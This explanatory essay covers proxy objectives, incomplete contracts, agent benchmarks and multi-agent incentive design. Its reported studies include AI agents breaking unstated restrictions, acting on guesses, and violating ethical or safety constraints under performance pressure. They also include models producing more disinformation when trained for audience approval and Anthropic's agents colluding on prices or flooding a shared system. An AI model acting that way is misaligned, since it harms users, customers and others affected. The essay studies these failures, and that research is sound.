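*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which this happens. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about. The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum. The agent's objective, called a proxy, depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and the agent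 keeps increasing the proxy as far as the resources allow.

Their first theorem is that if the state settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in its objective.

This may do little harm, as in the example with square roots. The second theorem covers cases where it does a lot. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the person is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Then fully optimising any incomplete proxy brings true utility down to u or below, for any u, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

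This is because one state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least u, and from there the agent can still raise the score by lowering an omitted attribute and raising one the proxy includes. The highest scores therefore all lie in states worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If, for some u, the set of states worth at least u isn't compact, there is an incomplete proxy that an agent can optimise fully while returning again and again to states worth at least u.

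Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on raising that attribute. The condition holds if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the amount of resource needed to raise an attribute by one unit never approaches zero.

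The number of omitted attributes hardly matters. An objective that covers 999 attributes out of 1,000 can still lead to an unlimited loss if the last one can fall without limit. Few real things can, so in practice the loss depends on how bad the omitted attribute's worst level is. (Sourbut and colleagues' bound on the principals' loss is finite because it scales with the size of their payoffs.)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but they include only the first two in the objective because these are easier to measure. In the calculation, true utility rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers choose. The example uses an assumed formula, so it doesn't show that real websites behave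 this way.

A designer could try to avoid the problem by writing a fuller objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information a fixed objective about outcomes must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. In their simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others, and the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The objective must then contain at least D/p bits, where p is the chance that a given outcome is reachable and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. In effect, the designer needs a list of safe outcomes long enough to include a reachable one.

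Marklund and colleagues estimate that for an AI agent maintaining a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of entries. Providing that much information would be infeasible, but the estimate depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is reachable, and we want a safe result half the time, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. This is a lower bound, so the true requirement could be larger, but the formula shows that the requirement is infeasible only if we already know that safe outcomes are very rare.

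### Holding back the agent or updating its objective

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some objective containing very little information does better than an uninformed choice if the agent pursues it weakly enough. In the town, this means stopping the schools agent near the even split, though knowing where to stop requires information about parks.

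Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove results for two other remedies, assuming that U has diminishing returns and C has rising costs. The first requires the agent to hold every omitted attribute at its present level, so anything that raises its score also raises true utility. If schools have 2 units, parks have 5 and 3 are idle, the schools agent spends the idle 3 on schools and the town gets 4.47. But if schools have 1 unit and parks have 9, no units are idle, so the agent cannot improve schools and the town stays at 4.00. It is also hard to keep an agent from affecting many things that nobody has listed.

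The second remedy is to update the objective repeatedly. This can't guarantee improvement if the agent may waste resources, because between two updates it could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for the attributes in its objective. At each update, the person names the J attributes with the highest sensitivities. True utility rises as long as the agent doesn't move too far between updates. If schools start with 1 unit and parks with 9, their sensitivities are 0.50 and 0.17, so the person names schools and stops the agent when each has 5 units and the sensitivities are equal.

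With more goods, this process can stall. Suppose there are 1, 1 and 8 units of three goods, the total value is the sum of the square roots of these amounts, and the objective can name only one good. The total value is equally sensitive to the first two goods, so an agent told to raise the first might take from the second, which would bring no gain. The total value would then stay at 4.83, although an even split would give 5.48.

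Combining the two remedies solves this. If the objective can include two goods, the person chooses the most and least sensitive ones, and the agent holds the remaining good fixed. The agent then evens out the first and third goods at 4.5 units each, which raises the value to 5.24. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating such steps converges to the best possible state.

The person has to keep observing the state of the world, know which attributes currently matter most, and change the objective each time before the agent goes too far, and the agent must not interfere with these changes. Updating the objective therefore works well for attributes that the person left out to save effort, but it can't help with an attribute that nobody has noticed.

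### What fills the gaps in a contract

People who write contracts also struggle to specify everything they intend. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. It looks complete, but the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas, and the farmer doesn't intend to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop. Contracts leave things out because people can't foresee everything, drafting is costly, courts can't verify some facts, and the parties sometimes expect to renegotiate when they know more. Designers of AI systems leave things out of objectives for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard incomplete objectives as routine and largely unavoidable.

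Contracts that leave things out can still work because they come with implied terms. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or a good reputation, or feeling ashamed. If the parties disagree, a court can settle the matter. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these incentives to avoid the vase, so it knocks it over.

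LaCroix (2026) notes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that human agents bring their own values to a job, and these may conflict with their employer's. An artificial agent has no inherent values, so its objective conflicts with its principal's only because people can't specify the objective completely and correctly. A designer therefore doesn't have to overcome selfish motives in the agent, but also can't rely on it to have moral values that would make up for what the objective leaves out.

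Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can predict which actions a community would condemn and assign those actions lower utility, rather than programming the robot with a fixed list of norms. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but wrong again if the vase is sacred to the patients. They also mention a more modest lesson from economics, that it can be better not to reward something even when it can be measured. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get less of the creative problem-solving that the tests don't measure, so a fixed salary may work better.

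### Tests on AI agents

The comparison with contracts dates from 2018. Language models have since been trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which should cover much of what instructions leave unstated, such as that people don't want their vases broken. Several recent experiments examine how well AI agents fill the gaps in their instructions.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions of a directory. It combined five models with four harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools, and ran every combination three times. Some versions of the tasks stated all the restrictions on what the agent could do, and others made them ambiguous or left them out, but the benchmark judged every version by the full set.

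| Restrictions | Task completed | No restriction broken | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Left out | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents completed as many tasks without the restrictions as with them, so someone who checked only the finished work would not have noticed a problem. They also seldom asked for clarification. Huang and colleagues estimate that even if every agent that asked had received full instructions, only 3.2 per cent of runs with the restrictions left out would have succeeded. But a success rate of exactly zero suggests that many of the omitted restrictions were impossible to guess, so a conscientious person might have broken them too.

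Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tried to avoid this problem by using only requirements that an agent could discover by looking around. For example, a user who asks an agent to "delete old documents to free up space" doesn't want to lose active projects or files without a backup. Two experts checked that each scenario reflected what users would generally expect. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3 per cent of the 205 scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and another had passed, so the requirements could be inferred, but the failure rate in everyday use should be lower.

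Agents often act even when they are unsure. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task and varied how clearly the instructions identified the action and its target. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model and harness. They were only slightly less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a live system used by others. Ji and colleagues had turned off human approval of each action, so the experiment measures the agents' own caution.

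An agent can also recognise a norm without giving it enough weight. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put 12 models under pressure to meet a performance target that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety constraints. Violation rates ranged from 0.0 to 62.8 per cent and were 25 per cent or higher for most models. Some models later judged their own actions unethical. They could evidently predict the condemnation, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had hoped, but hadn't given it enough weight.

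Training can leave out a value even when the model's instructions include it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. The audience saw only the messages, so a false claim could win if it sounded convincing. Harmful content such as misrepresentation and disinformation increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest increase was in one model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose by 189 per cent, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent.

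In the other two comparisons, both involving the second model's social media posts, disinformation fell from 7.8 per cent to 6.6 or 5.5 per cent, depending on the training method. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't allow for this, because in their model every omitted attribute competes with the others for resources. Accuracy doesn't always compete with popularity, and when it doesn't, training for popularity needn't make a model less accurate.

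## Incentives that bring different objectives to a common result

Agents with incomplete or self-interested objectives can still reach a good result if each is made to account for its effect on the others. A designer can build that effect into an agent's reward, or an authority can charge the agent for it. Agents that expect to meet again, or that can sign contracts, may reach a good result without either measure. How much agents gain depends on how badly they do without these incentives.

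### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy expresses this loss as a ratio. For agents that want to keep costs low, it is the total cost in their worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost they could achieve. A ratio of 1 means self-interested agents do as well as they would under a perfect planner. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999, but the idea that selfish choices can be wasteful goes back at least to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920.

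In Pigou's example, a large number of drivers travel from a suburb to a train station. A wide, roundabout highway always takes one hour. A short, narrow one takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and the average journey lasts an hour. If only a fraction x took it, the average would be

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²,

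which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers then need an hour, as before, and the other half need 30 minutes. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Nobody is worse off than in the equilibrium, but the even split isn't stable, because any driver on the wide road could save half an hour by switching.

Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, proves that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in a network of any size if each road's delay has the form ax + b and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. The ratio can be much higher when delays rise more steeply. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, selfish drivers still all use it and still need an hour. Sending about 21 per cent of them along the wide road would cut the average to 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 3.5. It grows without limit as the exponent increases.

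In the two-road game, where higher numbers are better, dividing the best total by the equilibrium total gives 8/6, which happens to be 4/3 again. But this ratio depends on where we put the zero of the drivers' utility functions. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves all preferences the same but lowers the ratio to 28/26, or about 1.08. The ratio means more when it compares travel times, because they have a natural zero and utilities don't.

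Building more roads can make the loss worse. Suppose there are two routes, each made up of a narrow road that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it, and a wide road that always takes one hour. The two routes have these roads in opposite orders. Drivers divide evenly, and every journey takes an hour and a half. Planners then connect the midpoints of the routes with a link that takes no time. Drivers can now use both narrow roads, and in equilibrium they all do, so every journey takes two hours. This is Braess's paradox, which Dietrich Braess described in 1968.

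Real traffic may waste less than these examples suggest. *Selfishness need not be bad* computed the price of anarchy for an area of Beijing and reports the surprising result that drivers' own choices were almost as efficient as possible. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) reports a price of anarchy of exactly 1 for a model of Sioux Falls when there are fewer than about 37,000 trips an hour. It rises above 1 in moderate traffic and falls back towards 1 when traffic is very heavy. The same paper constructs a network of three roads in which selfish choices are wasteful at every level of traffic, so this pattern isn't general. A value near 1 means that sending the same cars by other routes would hardly help. The roads may still be congested, and the measure leaves out what the city would gain if fewer people drove.

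AI agents can also overuse a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. Agents with no other way to coordinate began polling the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

### Rewarding agents for the difference they make

A designer can try to give agents objectives that avoid such losses. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) studied how to turn a "world utility", which rates the behaviour of a whole system, into a "private utility" for each agent. Their examples include groups of satellites and planetary rovers. They point out that a designer has more freedom than a government, which has to add laws and penalties to whatever its citizens already want.

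The first requirement is that a change by one agent alone raises that agent's private utility exactly when it raises the world utility. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) calls a system that meets this requirement *factored*. A system can fail the requirement even if its private utilities add up to the world utility. The two drivers' payoffs add up to total welfare, yet a driver on the beachfront still gains by joining the other on the Autobahn, which lowers the total.

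The simplest factored system gives every agent the group's total reward. This works for two drivers, but in a large group an agent can hardly tell how its own choice affected its reward. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert call the second requirement *learnability*. It is roughly the effect of an agent's own choice on its reward, divided by the random variation in that reward.

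Suppose 1,000 drivers play the two-road game in 500 separate pairs, and each driver receives the total from all 500 games. One driver's partner always takes A, so that driver adds 2 to the total by taking B instead of A. The other 998 drivers are still learning and choose at random, so the total has a standard deviation of about 73. That one driver would have to try each road more than 10,000 times before the gain of 2 was twice its standard error.

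Wolpert and Tumer's solution is to pay each agent the total minus what the total would be without that agent:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ).

Here G is the world utility, a is the list of everyone's choices, and a₋ᵢ is that list without agent *i*. They call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never been born. Researchers now usually call it a difference reward. It is factored because agent *i*'s choice has no effect on the second term, so changing that choice shifts Dᵢ and G by the same amount. It is also much easier to learn from. In the example with 500 pairs, the other 499 games add the same amount to both terms and cancel out, so our driver needs to try each road only once.

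For driver 1 in a single two-road game, the difference reward is as follows.

| Roads taken by drivers 1 and 2 | Total | Total without driver 1 | Driver 1's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B and A | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| A and B | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| B and B | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If driver 2 is on A, driver 1 gets 0 for A and 2 for B, so it takes B. If driver 2 is on B, driver 1 gets 6 for A and −2 for B, so it takes A. Both ways of splitting the drivers between A and B are now stable. Because total welfare has become the game's potential, the drivers face the same coordination problem as a team would, and they still have to work out who takes A and who takes B.

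The designer also needs to know what would have happened without each agent. Wolpert and Tumer delete the agent's contribution from the record and apply the formula for G to what remains, which avoids simulating an alternative history. A designer who can observe only the total, such as a company's annual profit, can't use this method because they don't have the formula.

### Charging for the harm done

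An authority can create the same incentive for self-regarding agents without rewriting their objectives. If G is the sum of the agents' payoffs, we can separate agent *i*'s own payoff, uᵢ, from everyone else's:

Dᵢ = uᵢ − (the others' total without agent *i* − the others' total with agent *i*).

The part in brackets is the harm agent *i* does to the others. A self-regarding agent that must pay for this harm therefore faces the same incentives as one with a difference reward. If both drivers take A, each reduces the other's payoff from 6 to 3, pays 3, and is left with 0. A driver who moves to B harms nobody, pays nothing and keeps 2. Once the drivers split, neither harms the other, so the authority collects no money.

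With many drivers, the charge for using a road is the extra delay that one more car causes each of the others, multiplied by the number of cars. If x cars each take time c(x), the charge is x · c′(x). Roughgarden shows that when every road carries this charge, calculated for the best possible flow of traffic, that flow becomes an equilibrium. On Pigou's narrow road, c(x) = x and half the drivers should use it, so the charge is worth half an hour. Each driver there travels for half an hour and pays the equivalent of another half hour, so the two roads are equally attractive.

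However, every driver still bears a cost of one hour, including any toll. The average journey is a quarter of an hour shorter, but the toll revenue per driver is also worth a quarter of an hour, so the whole gain goes to whoever collects it. If the authority divides the revenue equally among all drivers, whichever road they took, each driver's cost falls to 3/4 of an hour. Whether drivers support the toll may therefore depend on how the revenue is used.

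The calculation also assumes that all drivers put the same price on their time. If some care less about money than others, a toll in dollars can't reflect everyone's delay correctly without a common scale. Cities still use road tolls. *Selfishness need not be bad* (2017) lists Singapore, London, Stockholm and Milan, and describes a considerable reduction in rush-hour congestion in central Singapore.

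### Results with learning agents

Wolpert and Tumer tested difference rewards on simulated computer networks in which each router is an agent that decides where to send packets of data. In the usual method, each router sends its packets along the path that delays them least and ignores the delay they cause to other traffic. Wolpert and Tumer compared these routers with ones that learned from an approximate difference reward, by looking up the most similar situation in their records and choosing what had worked best.

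Wolpert and Tumer then added links of the kind that cause Braess's paradox. In one network with light traffic, a new link reduced the average cost per packet from about 55.5 to 31 under both methods. With four times as much traffic, the same link raised the cost from 72.0 to 87.4 under the usual method, but only from 72.3 to 73.4 for the learning routers. They report that the learning routers' largest advantage was 32 per cent, although their figures for one small network (8.35 against 5.93) imply 41 per cent.

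In these comparisons, a version of the algorithm with full knowledge of the traffic made some of the learning routers' decisions, to stand in for a more sophisticated learner. Without this help, the learning routers did worse than the usual method in the largest network. The results are therefore good evidence that the reward gives the right incentive, but weaker evidence that a simple learner can find the best routes on its own.

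Tumer and Wolpert compared difference rewards with giving every agent the total as its reward. They simulated faulty measuring devices, each with a fixed error, and assigned each one an agent that decided whether to include it. The agents had to find a subset whose errors nearly cancelled out. With 100 agents and 200 rounds, agents that received the total struggled to learn. The most successful agents each received the total minus its average over the choices that agent could have made. In the two-road game, if we weight both roads equally, this reward would be −1 for joining a driver on A and +1 for taking B.

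That version was also the only one whose advantage over random choice grew with the number of agents. With 1,000 agents, its error was as little as one-twentieth the error of a simple search that kept every helpful change. The ordinary difference reward didn't scale as well, so the choice of what to subtract can matter a great deal even though every version is factored.

More recent methods often adjust how agents learn as well as what they receive. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods that modify the reward, for example by adding a penalty when an agent earns less than others (envy) or more than others (guilt). The paper's own method changes the gradient, the direction in which a learning algorithm adjusts an agent's behaviour to improve its score. At each step, it combines the gradient of the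 group's score, the gradient of the agent's own score, and a term that steers learning towards a stable point.

Li and colleagues wanted agents to reach a high total reward without sacrificing any individual's reward during training. In a two-player example, agents trained only on the total reached the best outcome in 65 steps, but player 1's reward rose and fell sharply before then. The combined method took 100 steps and kept player 1's reward high throughout. It also did better than the alternatives in several larger games, including one in which agents must share the work of cleaning a river. Like difference rewards, the method requires someone to control the training of all the agents.

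### Taking turns

Often nobody has that control, because the agents belong to different people or companies. Suppose the drivers still care only about their own payoffs and nobody charges them, but they meet every morning. They could take turns on the Autobahn, each getting 6 one day and 2 the next, for an average of 4, compared with 3 if both always take A.

Each driver needs a reason to take the beachfront when its turn comes. Suppose both drivers know that if either breaks the arrangement, they will both take A from then on. This threat is credible because taking A is each driver's best choice when the other does so. Let δ be the weight a driver gives the next round compared with the present one. It may be below 1 because the driver is impatient or because there may not be a next round. A driver whose turn it is to take B gets 2 today and 6 tomorrow by keeping to the arrangement, or 3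 on both days by breaking it. Every later pair of days repeats the comparison, so the driver keeps to the arrangement if

2 + 6δ ≥ 3 + 3δ, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

The driver whose turn it is to take A already gets 6 and can't gain by switching, so turn-taking is stable when the next round counts at least a third as much as the present one. A self-interested driver then gives way today because it will have the Autobahn tomorrow. The condition is the same inequality as for drivers who care about each other, with tomorrow's payoff in place of the other driver's.

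The requirement is easy to meet. If δ is the probability of another round, 1/3 is enough, even though the drivers then expect to meet only 1.5 times. But they must not know which round is the last. In a known last round, the driver who is due to take B has no later rounds to gain from, so he takes A instead. The driver who is due to take B in the round before then has no reason to do so either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

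Repetition makes good outcomes possible but doesn't guarantee them. Both drivers taking A every day is still an equilibrium. If the drivers are patient enough, an arrangement in which driver 1 has the Autobahn seven days out of ten is also an equilibrium, with average payoffs of 4.8 for driver 1 and 3.2 for driver 2. Game theorists have proved, in results called "folk theorems", that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on it.

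The drivers also have to coordinate their turns. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Although the agents could talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

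### Mediators and contracts

A driver who meets a different stranger every morning can't rely on giving way today and being given way to tomorrow. A public record of past behaviour can help, but it must be quite detailed. If a driver refuses to give way to someone who has cheated before, the record must show who the other driver was, or the refusal will look like cheating.

Another option is a mediator that drives on behalf of anyone who asks. Suppose it announces that if both drivers delegate, it will toss a coin to decide who takes A and who takes B, and if only one delegates, it will send that driver to A. A driver sent to B can't switch to A, because the mediator controls the car. If driver 2 delegates, driver 1 expects 4 from delegating too, compared with 3 from taking A and 2 from taking B. If driver 2 doesn't delegate, the mediator puts driver 1 on A, which is driver 1's best road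 anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse than choosing a road oneself.

The drivers could also sign a contract. If driver 1 takes A and pays driver 2 an amount t to take B, driver 1 gets 6 − t and driver 2 gets 2 + t. Any payment between 1 and 3 leaves both better off than in the traffic jam, where each gets 3. The exact payment would depend on how they bargain. A court would need to enforce only the payment, not the choice of roads. If t is 2, driver 1 does better on A whatever driver 2 does, and driver 2 then prefers the 4 it gets on B to the 3 it would get on A. The contract therefore also determines which driver takes which road, which the difference reward did not.

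*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* describes how agents can exchange shares of their future payoffs instead of paying each other for particular actions. If each driver gives the other 30 per cent of its payoff, taking different roads becomes stable, with 4.8 going to the driver on A and 3.2 to the driver on B. The contract needn't mention roads, which would be useful when nobody can list the relevant actions in advance, but it doesn't determine which driver gets the Autobahn.

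*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) extends contracts to games that unfold over many steps. Agents can voluntarily agree to binding transfers of reward that depend on the state of the game. The paper proves that if the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the agents' plans would still be in their interest at any point the game might reach, which rules out empty threats.) This result is much stronger than the folk theorems, which allow bad equilibria alongside good ones.

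The two-road game shows why contracts can have this effect. Suppose driver 1 may offer a contract that driver 2 can only accept or refuse. Driver 2 will accept any contract that gives it even slightly more than 3. Driver 1 keeps the rest, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. But learning agents don't automatically find such contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues ran into practical problems when they trained agents on several social dilemmas, which are games where individual and collective interests conflict. They developed a training method that led to high total welfare.

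*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four mechanisms, namely repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts, on six language models, which played four social dilemmas in every possible combination. Without a mechanism, all the models consistently refused to cooperate. Contracts and mediation worked best, while repetition worked much less well when the models' partners varied. The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful models became more common. Cooperation then increased under the mechanisms, whereas such selection favours agents that don't cooperate in an ordinary social dilemma.

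The models mostly explained their choices by their own interests, and cooperated when the rules made cooperation benefit them. These explanations may not reveal why a model made a choice, but we would expect self-regarding agents to change their behaviour in this way. The change also suggests that a designer who can't trust other people's agents to be kind may do better to change the rules than to appeal to the agents' values.

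Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. The two drivers need something more because their traffic jam is Pareto-optimal. They can both gain only by alternating, tossing a coin or making a payment.

### Cooperation that harms outsiders

These mechanisms raise the payoffs of the agents that use them but can harm everyone else. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which competing sellers each set a price for the same product. All the agents bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. If such sellers met only once, each would have a reason to undercut the others until the price was close to cost.

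When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Like the vending-machine agents, they did not need to share an objective.

An agreement among sellers to keep prices high is stable if they value future profits enough. Suppose n sellers share the market equally at a high price, and any undercutting leads all of them to sell at cost from then on. A seller that undercuts slightly gets almost the whole market's profit for one round and nothing afterwards. A seller that keeps to the agreement gets 1/n of that profit in every round, which is worth 1/(n(1 − δ)) times the market's profit in one round, where δ is the value of profit in the next round relative to the same profit now. Keeping to the agreement is better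 if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is about 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight, so larger groups should find it harder to collude, although eight sellers can still do so if they expect to keep trading.

When Anthropic removed all direct channels between the sellers, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone would not prove it, because sellers that compete down to cost also end up with identical prices. To distinguish the two, readers would need to know how far the matched prices were above the wholesale price, which Anthropic does not report.

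For the sellers, the agreement solves the same problem as the drivers' turn-taking, but the sellers' total leaves out the customers. A higher price transfers money from customers to sellers and also prevents some purchases that would have benefited both. A difference reward based only on the sellers' combined profit would make this worse, since it would reward each seller for keeping prices high.

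Wolpert and Tumer give antitrust law as an example of changing agents' rewards to protect a wider interest. Such a law discourages cooperation between sellers, whereas the contracts and tolls above encourage cooperation. Antitrust law is easiest to enforce when sellers leave messages about minimum prices. If the agents that only watched the listings board kept prices above cost, a ban on private messages would not have stopped them.

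## Communication between agents whose objectives differ

The sellers could arrange prices by message because each gained when the others kept prices high. In general, how much agents can usefully tell one another depends on how closely their objectives agree. Even agents with the same payoff may need to communicate, because one of them may not know what that payoff is.

### Teaching a robot what to want

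Suppose someone buys a household robot but can't write down everything that makes an outcome good or bad. The robot could watch its owner and work out which objective would explain the owner's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with this. A robot that adopted the objective of someone who makes coffee every morning would want coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't give a good lesson, since the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

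Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a different model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called the assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world, and at each step both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ describes what the human values. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and learns more by observing what the human does. The robot's objective is always to raise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

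The robot can get more reward if it knows θ, so it has a reason to watch the human and ask questions even if nobody programs it to learn. The human's reward depends on what the robot does later, so the human may accept a little less reward now to teach the robot more clearly, without having to be persuaded.

The shared payoff also makes the best plan easier to compute. Because θ is the only private information, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can rewrite the game as a POMDP for a single agent, which is exponentially easier to solve than a general Dec-POMDP. The robot only needs to track the current state and its beliefs about θ, not the whole history. But this method finds the best plan for two parties who can agree on it beforehand, and a new owner has not agreed on a plan with the robot.

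The main example in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" involves a person who needs office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

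Someone who ignored the robot would make two paperclips if θ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below, because making one of each is worth θ + (1 − θ) = 1, which is never more than the better of the other two options. The robot would therefore learn only whether θ is above or below 1/2. After seeing two staples, it would estimate the mean of θ as 1/4 and make 90 staples.

If θ is actually 0.49, this is a waste. The person's staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 and the robot's 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, for a total of 46.92. Suppose the person makes one of each instead, and the robot takes this to mean that θ is close to 1/2. The robot then makes 50 of each, and the total is 1 + 50 = 51. The person's own items are worth 0.02 less than before, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

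The same comparison for other values of θ shows when teaching the robot is worthwhile. Making one of each is better than making two paperclips if 51 > 92θ, and better than making two staples if 51 > 92(1 − θ). The person therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot is right to conclude that θ is near 1/2. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only slightly, from 69 to 69.27, but even a robot that knew θ exactly would raise it only to 69.28.

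Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human steering a robot around a grid with two areas of high reward. A human acting as if alone goes straight to the best square and stays there, while one who is teaching visits both areas. Teaching gave better results on all three of their measures, including how much reward the robot later missed. Because an algorithm played the human, the simulation is evidence about how people should teach rather than how they actually teach.

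### When the robot misreads the lesson

A lesson only works if the robot knows it is being taught. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, consider a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person who can take either route. If grass is allowed, a "literal" person, who just wants to arrive, is equally likely to take either. A "pedagogic" person, who wants to teach the robot, walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both people take the pavement.

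Suppose the robot is undecided about whether grass is allowed and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the chance that grass is allowed at 1/3. If it assumes the person is teaching, it puts the chance at zero, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. But if the person was merely walking home across a park where grass is allowed, the robot that assumed teaching will be certain of something false. Assuming that a real teacher is literal is a milder mistake, because the robot only learns less than it could have.

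Milli and Dragan prove that in every common-payoff game, it is safer for a robot to assume that a person is literal, meaning that they don't adapt their behaviour to teach the robot, than to assume that they are teaching. The proof starts with a literal person and a robot that responds to them in the best possible way. If the person begins adapting their behaviour to teach this robot, the payoff can't fall. If instead the person stays literal and the robot begins expecting to be taught, the payoff can't rise, because the robot was already giving the best response. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is literal therefore always does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes the person is teaching.

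Milli and Dragan checked this against demonstrations from 60 people, who moved through a grid in which each colour of tile was either safe or lost them points. Some earned points only from their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive any points the learner earned. The robot that interpreted demonstrations as teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching, as the proof implies. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach. One reason is that people vary. The model of a teacher described only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. But this explained only part of the shortfall, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

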